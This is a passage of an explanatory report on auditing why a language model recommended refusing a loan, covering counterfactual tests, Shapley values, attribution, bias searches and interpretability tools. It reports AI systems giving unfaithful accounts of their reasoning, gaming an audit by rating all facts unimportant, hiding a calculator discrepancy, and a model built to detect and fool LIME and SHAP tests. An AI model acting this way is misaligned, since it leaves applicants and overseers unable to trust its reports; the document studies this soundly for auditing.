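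The correlation between stated and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlation was close to zero. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. For preferences that the researchers had not instilled, this training raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result for people in similar studies is about 0.8.

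A lender should be careful about relying on this result, because a correlation of 0.54 leaves most of the variation in the weights unexplained. The weights also describe a tendency over many choices, not the single decision the applicant wants to know about. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examined their own workings or had only learned to give reports that matched the weights.

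Training models to explain the causes of their everyday errors has been less successful. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected outputs, mostly from real user conversations, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In 26 of 30 runs, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a small program could produce. When the researchers replaced the parameter names "max" and "min" with neutral ones, the model made this error in only one of 30 runs. Training models on such cases made them considerably better at predicting whether a particular edit would change their output, but training them to explain the output in their own words gave weaker and mixed results.

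The same paper cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points when a planted hint was the cause but only 2 points on more general questions. Good results with hints may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method would work on loan files. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to a model can make an edit and see the result, so they don't need the model's prediction about it.

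### How to calculate a mention rate

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the answer to their question depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. A lender therefore needs a figure for its own model, prompt and kind of file. It can adapt the measure from the hint tests:

mention rate = cases where the factor changed the output and the explanation named it ÷ cases where the factor changed the output

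Suppose the lender takes 500 refused applications in which a landlord reported late rent. It runs each file through the model 20 times as it stands and 20 times with the late payments removed. If refusals fall by at least 10, it counts the late rent as having changed the output, since chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. Suppose 60 files qualify, and the original memo gives late rent as a reason in 21 of them. The mention rate is then 35%, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

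A lender that ran each version only once would count some files in which the recommendation changed by chance and not because of late rent, so the memo should not be expected to mention it in those files. Luo and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate by a factor between 0 and 1. If a fifth of the changes were due to chance, the factor would be 0.8 and the corrected rate about 44%.

The lender should decide what counts as a mention before it reads any memos. When Young rescored his cases with a procedure that first searched for set phrases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. For hints from the professor, it rose from 53.9% to 97.3%, probably because a text can refer to a professor without presenting his opinion as the reason for the answer. Similarly, a memo can list the landlord's note among the documents without giving late rent as a reason for refusal.

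A model could achieve a perfect mention rate by naming everything in the file, so the lender should also calculate how often a fact cited in the memo makes no difference to the recommendation. If removing the supposed income problem rarely changes the recommendation, the memos are unsound as well as incomplete.

Neither figure works well when two facts would each have led to a refusal. If low income and late rent are each enough, removing the late rent changes nothing, so the applicant's file is not counted. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A sufficiency test keeps only the facts that the explanation cites and checks whether the output stays the same. A comprehensiveness test removes those facts and checks whether the output changes.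 A memo that cited only income would pass the sufficiency test, because income alone leads to refusal, but would fail the comprehensiveness test, because the late rent still leads to refusal when income is removed.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to determine which of these tests is used, using adverse action notices as their example. Since a notice must give all the principal reasons, a lender should probably run both tests and look closely at any file where they disagree.

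### What the lender can do with the memo

The memo is useful as a hypothesis. It gives the lender a reason to test income first. A model's own suggestion of what to test is slightly better than another model's. The lender can get a better list of factors to test by asking the model for every reason rather than just for an explanation. Arunkumar found that this helped every open model that had room to improve, although those models were explaining a rule system's decisions rather than their own. He also had language models check the explanations. When he asked whether the reasons were correct, they passed nearly all of them, but a strong model did notice the failures when he asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

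The memo can also serve as a draft. Language models write clearly, and an officer who has established the reasons can use the model's wording for them. She should check the draft against the test results, because it is easy to leave in a fluent paragraph about income even if the results don't support it.

The lender should keep the memo in any case, along with the chain of thought if the provider supplies it. The memo shows what the officer had in front of her when she decided, and the lender may not be able to recreate it later.

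Luo and colleagues propose another use, which is to change the decision to fit the explanation. Software removes from the file everything the memo does not cite, then submits the shortened file to the model in a new conversation. The model no longer sees the late rent, so the late rent cannot influence the new recommendation. In the hint tests, this raised the correlation between stated and measured influence from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. The method depends on the software correctly identifying what the memo cites, and on the second memo citing the same facts as the first. It also discards evidence that a lender may have good reason to consider, since late rent is relevant to a loan in a way that a professor's guess is not to an exam question. Because the method produces a new recommendation, it cannot explain the refusal the applicant has already received.

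The memo alone cannot serve as the statement of reasons, because the applicant is entitled to the reasons for her own refusal. Even if memos mention 90% of the influences on the model's recommendations, that figure is an average over other people's files, and her memo may omit an influence. If the officer adopted the recommendation, the lender can only find out what produced it by testing the applicant's own file.

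## Testing what changed the output without seeing inside the model

To test the applicant's file, the lender needs only the file, the instructions it gave the model and the ability to run the model again. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Record the exact input, the model version and the settings.
2. List the facts that might have influenced the recommendation.
3. Change one fact at a time, keeping the file realistic.
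4. Run the original and each altered version many times.
5. Calculate how far each change moved the refusal rate, and how uncertain that figure is.
6. Change facts in combination.
7. Compare the results with the reason in the memo.

### Preparing the altered files

The lender should test other facts from the file as well as income, the reason given in the memo. If it tested only income, it would not discover that the late rent affected the output.

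*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to test facts that a model doesn't name. It analyses a scheme in which a model rates how much each fact influenced its answer, and a tester who can run only a limited number of tests mostly checks the facts with high ratings. The model loses points for any mismatch between its ratings and the test results, and noisy tests always produce some, so it scores best by rating every fact as unimportant. When the researchers spelled out the scoring, commercial models chose this strategy almost every time. They stopped when the tester chose which facts to check without regard to the ratings. The lender's model earns no points for its memo, but a developer could train a model on this kind of score. Reserving some runs for facts the memo leaves out is an easy precaution.

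The same fact often appears in several places. The landlord's note mentions the late rent, and the bank statements also show when the rent left the applicant's account. If the lender deletes the landlord's sentence but leaves the dates, it tests the effect of his remark, not the effect of the late payments. If it raises the income on the form but not the salary deposits, the model may refuse because the figures conflict.

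The lender also has to decide what to replace the fact with. The model may treat a note that doesn't mention punctuality differently from one that praises it. In this example, the lender deletes the sentence about late rent and changes the payment dates in the statements to match.

A useful control is a version of the landlord's note with new wording but the same meaning. Karvonen and colleagues found that outputs sometimes shifted for no apparent reason after minor changes in phrasing. For example, a story's heroine changed from Sarah to Anna. If rewording alone moves the refusal rate by five points, a five-point shift after an edit that changes the meaning is weak evidence that the new meaning caused it.

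### What the tests show about the refused loan

The effect of a factor is a difference between two rates:

effect = refusal rate with the original input − refusal rate with the factor changed

Suppose the lender runs each version 200 times, with these invented results:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 200 runs | Refusal rate | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 | 92% | |
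| Late payments removed | 36 | 18% | 74 ± 6.5 |
| Income raised by a tenth | 170 | 85% | 7 ± 6.2 |
| Postcode changed | 180 | 90% | 2 ± 5.6 |
| Income raised by half | 128 | 64% | 28 ± 7.6 |
| Late payments removed and income raised by a tenth | 18 | 9% | 83 ± 5.5 |

The figures after the ± signs are 95% margins of error. For two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs, the margin is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

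With refusal rates of 92% and 18% and 200 runs of each file, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 6.5 percentage points. One run of each file would not be enough, because at a refusal rate of 92%, two runs of the same file would give different results about 15% of the time.

The late payments clearly had a large effect. The effect of the postcode could be anything from about −4 to 8 points, so the lender can't tell whether the postcode had any effect.

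The interval for a tenth more income only just excludes zero, and it doesn't account for the number of comparisons. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a lender that tested 20 irrelevant facts would have a 64% chance of at least one. The usual precaution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Even with only the first three changes in the table, the threshold would be 1.7%. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for income about 2.7% of the time, so the income result would not meet that threshold.

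But raising her income by a tenth is a small change, whereas the first edit removed the late rent payments altogether, so comparing the two is not a fair test of the memo. The lender therefore also tried raising her income by half. The refusal rate fell by 28 points, so income did influence the recommendation, though far less than the late rent payments did.

The memo is seriously incomplete. When the late rent payments were removed, the model recommended approval in 82% of runs, but when the applicant's income was raised by half, it still recommended refusal in most runs. The memo would lead a reader to expect the opposite. If the loan officer adopted the model's recommendation without further review, the late rent payments are the principal reason for the refusal.

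The separate effects of the two facts, 74 and 7 points, add up to 81, and the lender measured 83 in the combined test. The difference is well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the two facts interact in this file.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect that the lender wants to be able to find. To detect a difference between p₁ and p₂ in four tests out of five (a "power" of 80%), it needs about this many runs per version:

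n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a drop from 92% to 87% takes about 590 runs, and detecting a drop from 92% to 90% takes about 3,200. So 200 runs are too few to tell whether the postcode had a small effect.

Large effects can be detected with far fewer runs. With 20 runs per version, the margin of error on the late-rent result would be about 21 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of 74 points. A lender could screen every candidate with 20 runs per version, then use 200 for the few that seem to matter. The second stage should use new runs, because the largest result in a noisy screen is likely to be an overestimate.

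Software can do much of this testing. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one language model proposes edits to a prompt, runs the target model again and measures the change. A typical investigation involved 5 to 15 experiments, each with 30 responses per version of the prompt in the main evaluation, and cost $1 to $2. A file with months of bank statements would cost more to test. The system also explains its findings, but the researchers consider many of these explanations partly wrong or incomplete, so they used only the measured outcomes as evidence. A lender using an automated investigation should do the same.

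Counting refusals works because the recommendation is either yes or no. If the lender wanted to know whether the late rent changed the wording of the memo, it would have to compare texts. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) proposes sampling many responses to the original and altered inputs and measuring how similar they are. A permutation test then shuffles the responses between the two groups to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) sets out the same approach for any model that a tester can sample. This approach can establish that the text changed and by how much, but someone has to read the memos to find out what changed.

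### When either of two facts would have been enough

Suppose a second applicant has late rent, a low income and a recent overdraft. The lender tests every combination of the three:

| Problems left in the file | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Overdraft | 16% |
| Late rent | 88% |
| Low income | 88% |
| Late rent and low income | 88% |
| Late rent and overdraft | 94% |
| Low income and overdraft | 94% |
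| All three | 94% |

If the lender removed one problem at a time from his actual file, removing either the late rent or the low income would not change the rate. Removing the overdraft would lower it from 94% to 88%. The lender would conclude that only the overdraft mattered, although it is the least important of the three.

Shapley values avoid this mistake. They come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a joint payoff among players. The lender starts from a file with none of the problems, adds them one at a time, and credits each with the resulting rise in the refusal rate. It repeats this for all six possible orders and averages each problem's credit. In three of the orders, the lender adds late rent before low income, and the rate rises by 78 points. In the other three, late rent comes after low income and adds nothing, so its average is 39. Low income also gets 39, and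 the overdraft gets 6. The three values add up to 84, the whole difference between 10% and 94%.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists them. The shares must add up to the total. Interchangeable factors must get equal shares, and a factor that never changes the payoff must get zero. If one payoff is the sum of two others, each factor's share of it must be the sum of its shares of those two.

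These are good reasons to use Shapley values for ranking the causes of a refusal, but a factor's share does not predict what would happen if the applicant fixed only that problem. Late rent has a share of 39 points, yet clearing it up would not improve this man's chances unless his income also rose.

The number of runs also grows quickly. At 200 runs per combination, three factors (eight combinations) take 1,600 runs, and ten factors (1,024 combinations) take over 200,000. Testers therefore usually sample some of the orders at random. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models' predictions about financial texts, also lists computation as a notable limitation.

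*llmSHAP* (2025) points out that Shapley's conditions assume the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of a language model that samples its answers. Using refusal rates largely solves this problem, because the underlying rate is fixed for a given model version and file, but the lender then has to report the margin of error on each share.

The shares also depend on the file used for comparison. Suppose a model refuses only when late rent and low income occur together. If a file with both is compared with one that has neither, each factor gets half the credit. If it is compared with a file that has late rent but a good income, low income gets all the credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses an equivalent example to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong. A Shapley value is therefore hard to interpret without its comparison file.

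### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A lender needs a counterfactual explanation to tell an applicant what would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who had argued that the GDPR gave no right to an explanation, proposed this form with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a lender tells someone with an income of £30,000 that she would have got the loan with £45,000. They argue that such a statement helps a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, even though it doesn't explain the algorithm's internal logic.

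A counterfactual test measures the effect of a given change, whereas a counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that would produce a desired result. For the man with three problems, fixing any one of them is not enough. The smallest change that works is to fix both the late rent and the low income.

When a model's answers are partly random, the lender must also decide what counts as a reversal. For the woman in the main example, removing the late payments produces approval in 82% of runs, which most people would call a reversal. She cannot now make those payments on time, but she could show that the landlord was mistaken. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the smallest change may not be the most useful, and suggest offering several changes, chosen partly by whether the person could make them. They also point out that changing one fact can change others. If she took a better-paid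 job, her next application would show a higher income but also a new employer, so a test that changes only the income may overstate her chance of approval.

### Tracing a recommendation to passages in the file

When testers don't know which facts to try, they can use attribution methods, which divide the file into sentences and estimate the influence of each. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes a random selection of sentences from the input and measures how probable the model's original response still is. After repeating this with different selections, it fits a simple formula that gives each sentence a weight. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered inputs were enough to score 98 sentences.

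The method can also explain a single statement within a response, such as the memo's claim that the applicant's income is too low. If the highest weight fell on a line in the bank statements, an officer could check whether the model had misread it, perhaps by mistaking a salary payment for a refund. Asking the model to cite its sources might not reveal this error, because a citation points to a passage that supports the statement, and the misread line doesn't support it.

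ContextCite needs the probability of the original response. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned token probabilities on request. A lender that can't get these probabilities could use the refusal rate over repeated runs instead, but this would cost much more. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require access to the model's internals or further training of the model.

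A single weight per sentence cannot show that two sentences matter only in combination. *SPEX* (2025) looks for such combinations in inputs of up to about 1,000 parts, relying on the observation that only a few combinations usually drive an output. A later version, ProxySPEX, is about as accurate with roughly a tenth of the model calls, according to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026). That review also finds that even researchers still struggle to interpret complex combinations of words. For a loan file, a lender would probably learn more by testing combinations of a few facts that a loan officer would recognise.

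Before using any of these methods, the lender has to define the output it wants to explain. If the model writes a chain of thought, its own earlier words are also inputs, and *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that they may rightly receive high scores. In the loan case, the word "refuse" might depend most on a sentence the model had just written about low income. That would correctly explain the last step, but it wouldn't help the applicant, who needs to know what in her file led to that sentence. The lender should therefore have the model write new reasoning in every run and measure how the documents affect the final recommendation.

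### Searching for factors that nobody suspected

The most worrying influences may be those the memo omits and the lender hasn't thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for them. A language model reads 30 sample files and suggests attributes that might affect decisions. For each attribute, software writes two versions of many files, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it. The target model decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.

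The analysis uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If an attribute had no effect, about as many pairs would change in one direction as in the other, and McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance is too large to be due to chance. The researchers apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes tested. They then report an attribute as an unmentioned influence only if the model cited it as a reason in 30% or fewer of the changed pairs.

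One of their three tasks was loan approval, with 2,500 synthetic applications and seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Five models favoured female applicants by between 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points. Two Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the largest effect, favouring applicants from ethnic minorities by 6 points, and it also favoured those from minority religions by 3.7 points. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, its responses described the applicant's level of debt as an insurmountable concern in one case and acceptable in the other.

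Not all of these influences are improper, and Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift. The edits may also have changed more than intended. A check for this removed 42% of the suggested attributes, but some flawed edits probably passed it. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain attributes, their method detected 85% of the planted biases, so finding no bias is some evidence that a model has none, but not proof. The method also cannot find an attribute that the first model never suggests.

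Many of these effects are so small that the lender would need thousands of runs to detect them in a single file. The search is more useful for finding more factors to test. If it showed that the lender's model responds to the tone of an application, the lender could rewrite this applicant's form in a more formal style and test that version too.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) automates more of the work. The target model identifies the concepts in a text and writes altered versions, and software rejects those that do not match the intended change. The method then maps how the concepts influence each other and the model's answer. The map might show, for example, that late rent affects the recommendation partly by making the applicant seem disorganised. But because the method relies on the model to identify the concepts, it could miss an influence the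 model does not identify.

If a lender finds that a fact improperly influences the model's output, instructing the model to ignore that fact may not fix the problem. In the mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues, three kinds of anti-bias instruction did not consistently reduce the gaps between neighbourhoods, and some widened them. A lender that adds such an instruction would have to repeat the tests with it in place.

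### Explanation methods that disagree or can be gamed

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often saw standard explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen two methods disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan. In a separate study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

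These were mostly older predictive models, but language models have the same problem. For the man with three problems, removing one at a time gives effects of 0, 0 and 6 points, while Shapley values give 39, 39 and 6. Both calculations are correct. The first measures what would happen if he fixed only one problem, and the second divides responsibility for the refusal among all three. A lender should decide which it needs before seeing the results, so that it can't pick the more convenient answer.

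Testers can easily manipulate the results by choosing which changes to compare. A lender that wanted to present income as the main reason for a refusal could compare doubling the applicant's income with removing one of her late payments. The resulting ranking would be misleading even though each test was accurate. Recording the factors, the size of each change and the number of runs in advance removes most of this freedom.

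Someone who controls the model can go further and build it to mislead these tests. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) attacked two popular tools that explain a prediction by altering the input and watching the output. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's answers on altered copies of a case, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both produce combinations of facts that real applicants rarely have, so the researchers built a system that recognised these artificial inputs. It decided real cases purely by race or gender, and artificial ones by something harmless. In one experiment, which used records of 1,000 German loan applicants, the harmless factor was the size of the repayments relative to income. The tools no longer identified the sensitive attribute as important.

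A lender has little reason to suspect its provider of this, but a supervisor who tests a lender's system has to consider it. Realistic edits to real files are the best defence, because a system can't easily tell them apart from ordinary applications. It also helps if the supervisor chooses the files and the lender does not know which requests are tests.

### When the model changes under the same name

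If the applicant complains three months after the refusal, the lender may no longer be able to test the model that assessed her. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It distinguishes a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model, from an alias, which is a general name for whichever version is current. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine providers offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases stood for. A lender should therefore use and record a snapshot name where it can.

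A provider can change safety filters, hidden instructions or the software that runs the model without changing the snapshot name. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders verify that they were using the system described in its published safety tests. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, reduces variation in the outputs of one version but does not keep that version in service.

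In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names 69,600 times over two months. Each response came with a "fingerprint", a code that OpenAI says identifies the configuration that produced it. Even the most stable dated snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common accounted for only 18.8% of its responses. A new fingerprint does not necessarily mean different behaviour, and OpenAI does not document exactly what the codes mean. But the lender cannot use them to prove that it has tested the same system, and OpenAI is phasing them out.

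The best protection against changes by the provider is to run the tests soon after the decision and to alternate between the original and altered files, so that any change during testing affects both. Before a later test, the lender can check whether the original file is still refused at the same rate. If the rate has fallen from 92% of runs to 60%, the lender is now testing a different system. A rate that is still 92% suggests, but does not prove, that nothing has changed.

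Lenders can also monitor the model between decisions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which a model is nearly tied between two outputs, so even a small change to the model shows up in its answers. The method needs only the text output and is cheap enough to run regularly. Lenders should check their contracts before testing heavily, because six of the nine providers in *Silent Updates* had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read that way.

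### What happened in the applicant's own run

All these tests measure what the model tends to do with a file, but the applicant's recommendation came from a single run. To replay that run without the late payments, the lender would have to reuse the random numbers that selected each token, as *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. A lender using a hosted model does not have those numbers. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that different assumptions about the randomness can also give different answers for the same model. A tester can still estimate these answers by running the model enough times.

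The refusal rates still set limits on the answer. Out of 100 runs, each with its own random numbers, 92 would end in refusal with the late payments in the file and 18 without them. If all 18 are among the original 92, removing the late payments would turn the other 74 refusals into approvals, which is 80% of the 92. At the other extreme, 8 of the 18 could be runs that originally ended in approval. Only 10 of the original 92 would then remain refusals, and the other 82, or 89%, would become approvals. Leaving aside the margin of error, there is therefore an 80 to 89% chance that the model would have recommended approving this applicant's loan if the file had not shown late rent.

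When the refusal rates with and without a fact are closer, the limits can be too wide to be of much use. If removing the fact lowered the refusal rate from 55% to 45%, the chance that it made the difference in a particular refusal could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. The lender could truthfully tell that applicant that the fact made a refusal more likely, but not that she would have got the loan without it.

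## What access to the model's internals adds

If the lender had run an open-weight model on its own computers, it could have saved the random numbers and replayed the applicant's own run without the late payments, instead of relying on an 80 to 89% chance. It could also have examined the computation that led from the file to the word "refuse". Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Interpretability methods work on these lists, and most produce results that an engineer has to interpret before anyone else can use them.

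### From token scores to circuit diagrams

Gradient attribution gives each token in the file a score, based on how much an output would change if the numbers representing that token changed very slightly. The output might be the gap between the model's scores for "refuse" and "approve". This takes little more computing than running the model once, whereas counterfactual tests can take hundreds of runs. But the lender wants to know what would happen without the late payments, and the effect of a tiny change can be a poor guide to that. If late rent and low income are each enough for a refusal, a slight change to either may have almost no effect, so both can get low scores.

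A probe is a simple classifier that scores an activation for the presence of a particular concept. To build one for late rent, an engineer would collect several hundred files, some that mention late rent and some that don't, record the model's activations on them, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The lie detector that Goyal and colleagues tested worked in much the same way. A high score on the applicant's file would mean that the model's activations represented the late rent, but the model could have produced its output without using that information.

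Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labelled examples, is a second network that learns a large dictionary of recurring patterns, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. For each token, it lists the active features and their strengths. A person or another language model then has to work out what each feature stands for by reading the passages that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps, so an influence may be missing from the list because no feature covers it.

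Circuit tracing takes one prompt and one output token, estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to that token, and links the features in a diagram. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. In one example, the model added 36 and 59. The diagram showed two parallel processes. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

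According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition from human writing but had to find its own way of doing it. The memo about the applicant's income could have a similar origin. But the lender can check the memo with a counterfactual test, without access to the model's internals, because changing the applicant's income or record of late rent would affect the decision differently depending on which one led to the refusal. Such a test could not have exposed the false account of the sum, because both methods give the same answer whenever the model adds correctly.

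Circuit tracing also gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated at the time that understanding one circuit took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file has thousands of words.

### Translating activations into text

Newer tools give their results in words. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first takes in one activation and writes a short description of it. The second produces a reconstruction of the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction closely matches the original, on the theory that a description must contain the right information if the second copy can recover the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their trained versions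 recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned a Russian speaker well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected faulty training data, and later found foreign prompts that had been translated into English while their replies had not. A lender's model might similarly guess an applicant's nationality from her statements without mentioning it in the memo.

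Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true, and the descriptions often include invented details. The one for a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring tokens. They checked only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text; claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify.

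The researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and test them by other means. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and circuit tracing supported this. In another test, they changed a planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", turned the edited text back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed about half the time.

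The method takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. At 300 tokens each, describing a 5,000-token loan file at a single layer would take 1.5 million tokens. The Jacobian lens, which takes less compute, lists the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) used it to find reasoning that did not appear in the output. If the lens listed "unreliable" just before the word "refuse", and the memo mentioned only income, the lender could test whether that concept affected the decision.

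### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied internal methods to decisions about people. They gave language models 111 real résumés from IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. The prompt asked the model whether to interview the candidate and included one of four warnings against discrimination. With this simple prompt, the warnings kept the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates below about two percentage points in the four open-weight models.

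The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The warnings stayed in place, but gaps appeared in every model. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap went from 2 points to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when commercial models had to write brief reasoning first, but it returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%.

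Averaged over the four warnings, the largest gap was 12 points, and for one combination of model, company and warning it reached about 15. The models also favoured women over men, generally by less. Meta's page included some language about diversity, but deleting it made little difference. The direction of these gaps may differ for other decisions, since the small models in Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage study refused more applications from Hispanic-majority neighbourhoods.

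The researchers searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning they checked. They also looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason. In one setting, it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed its decision, but its reasoning never acknowledged this. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams because the skills from her government work were "transferable", but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

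This result is worse than in most of the hint tests, where models mentioned the influence at least some of the time. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs it to reach an answer, as in a hard maths problem. A model can judge a résumé without written reasoning and easily produce a sensible justification for either decision. The same is probably true of many loan files.

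The researchers had needed only inputs and outputs to find the gaps. They used internal access to reduce them. First, they ran the open-weight models on a separate set of short invented scenarios, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race or gender. They then edited the activations while the model read the résumés. If v is an activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edited activation is

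v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activation lies towards one group or the other. The edit moves the activation to the midpoint along this direction and leaves its perpendicular components unchanged. The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most tests and stayed below 2.5 in all of them. The edit also worked on résumés without names that listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models had favoured the résumés that listed Howard or Morehouse, and removing names would not have prevented this.

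The edit had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points across models. With the realistic prompt, the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this 13.5-point rise looks too large for that. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size raises the average acceptance rate by at most six points, and closing gaps of that size for both race and gender raises it by at most 12. The edit probably also made the model less strict overall.

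Another 2025 study, by Nguyen and Tan, erased race-related information from two smaller models. This reduced bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. A lender that edited its model would therefore have to repeat its tests on its own prompts and files.

Internal access was less useful for explaining the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked for features related to race and gender that influenced the yes-or-no decision, and found signs that models with more of these features later showed larger gaps. But they had few models, and there were so many ways to run the analysis that they worried about finding a pattern by chance. When they tried to predict which warnings would fail, the results were inconsistent.

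### How reliable the methods are now

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus away from fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, a goal that had proved difficult to achieve (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It considers translating activations into text promising, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

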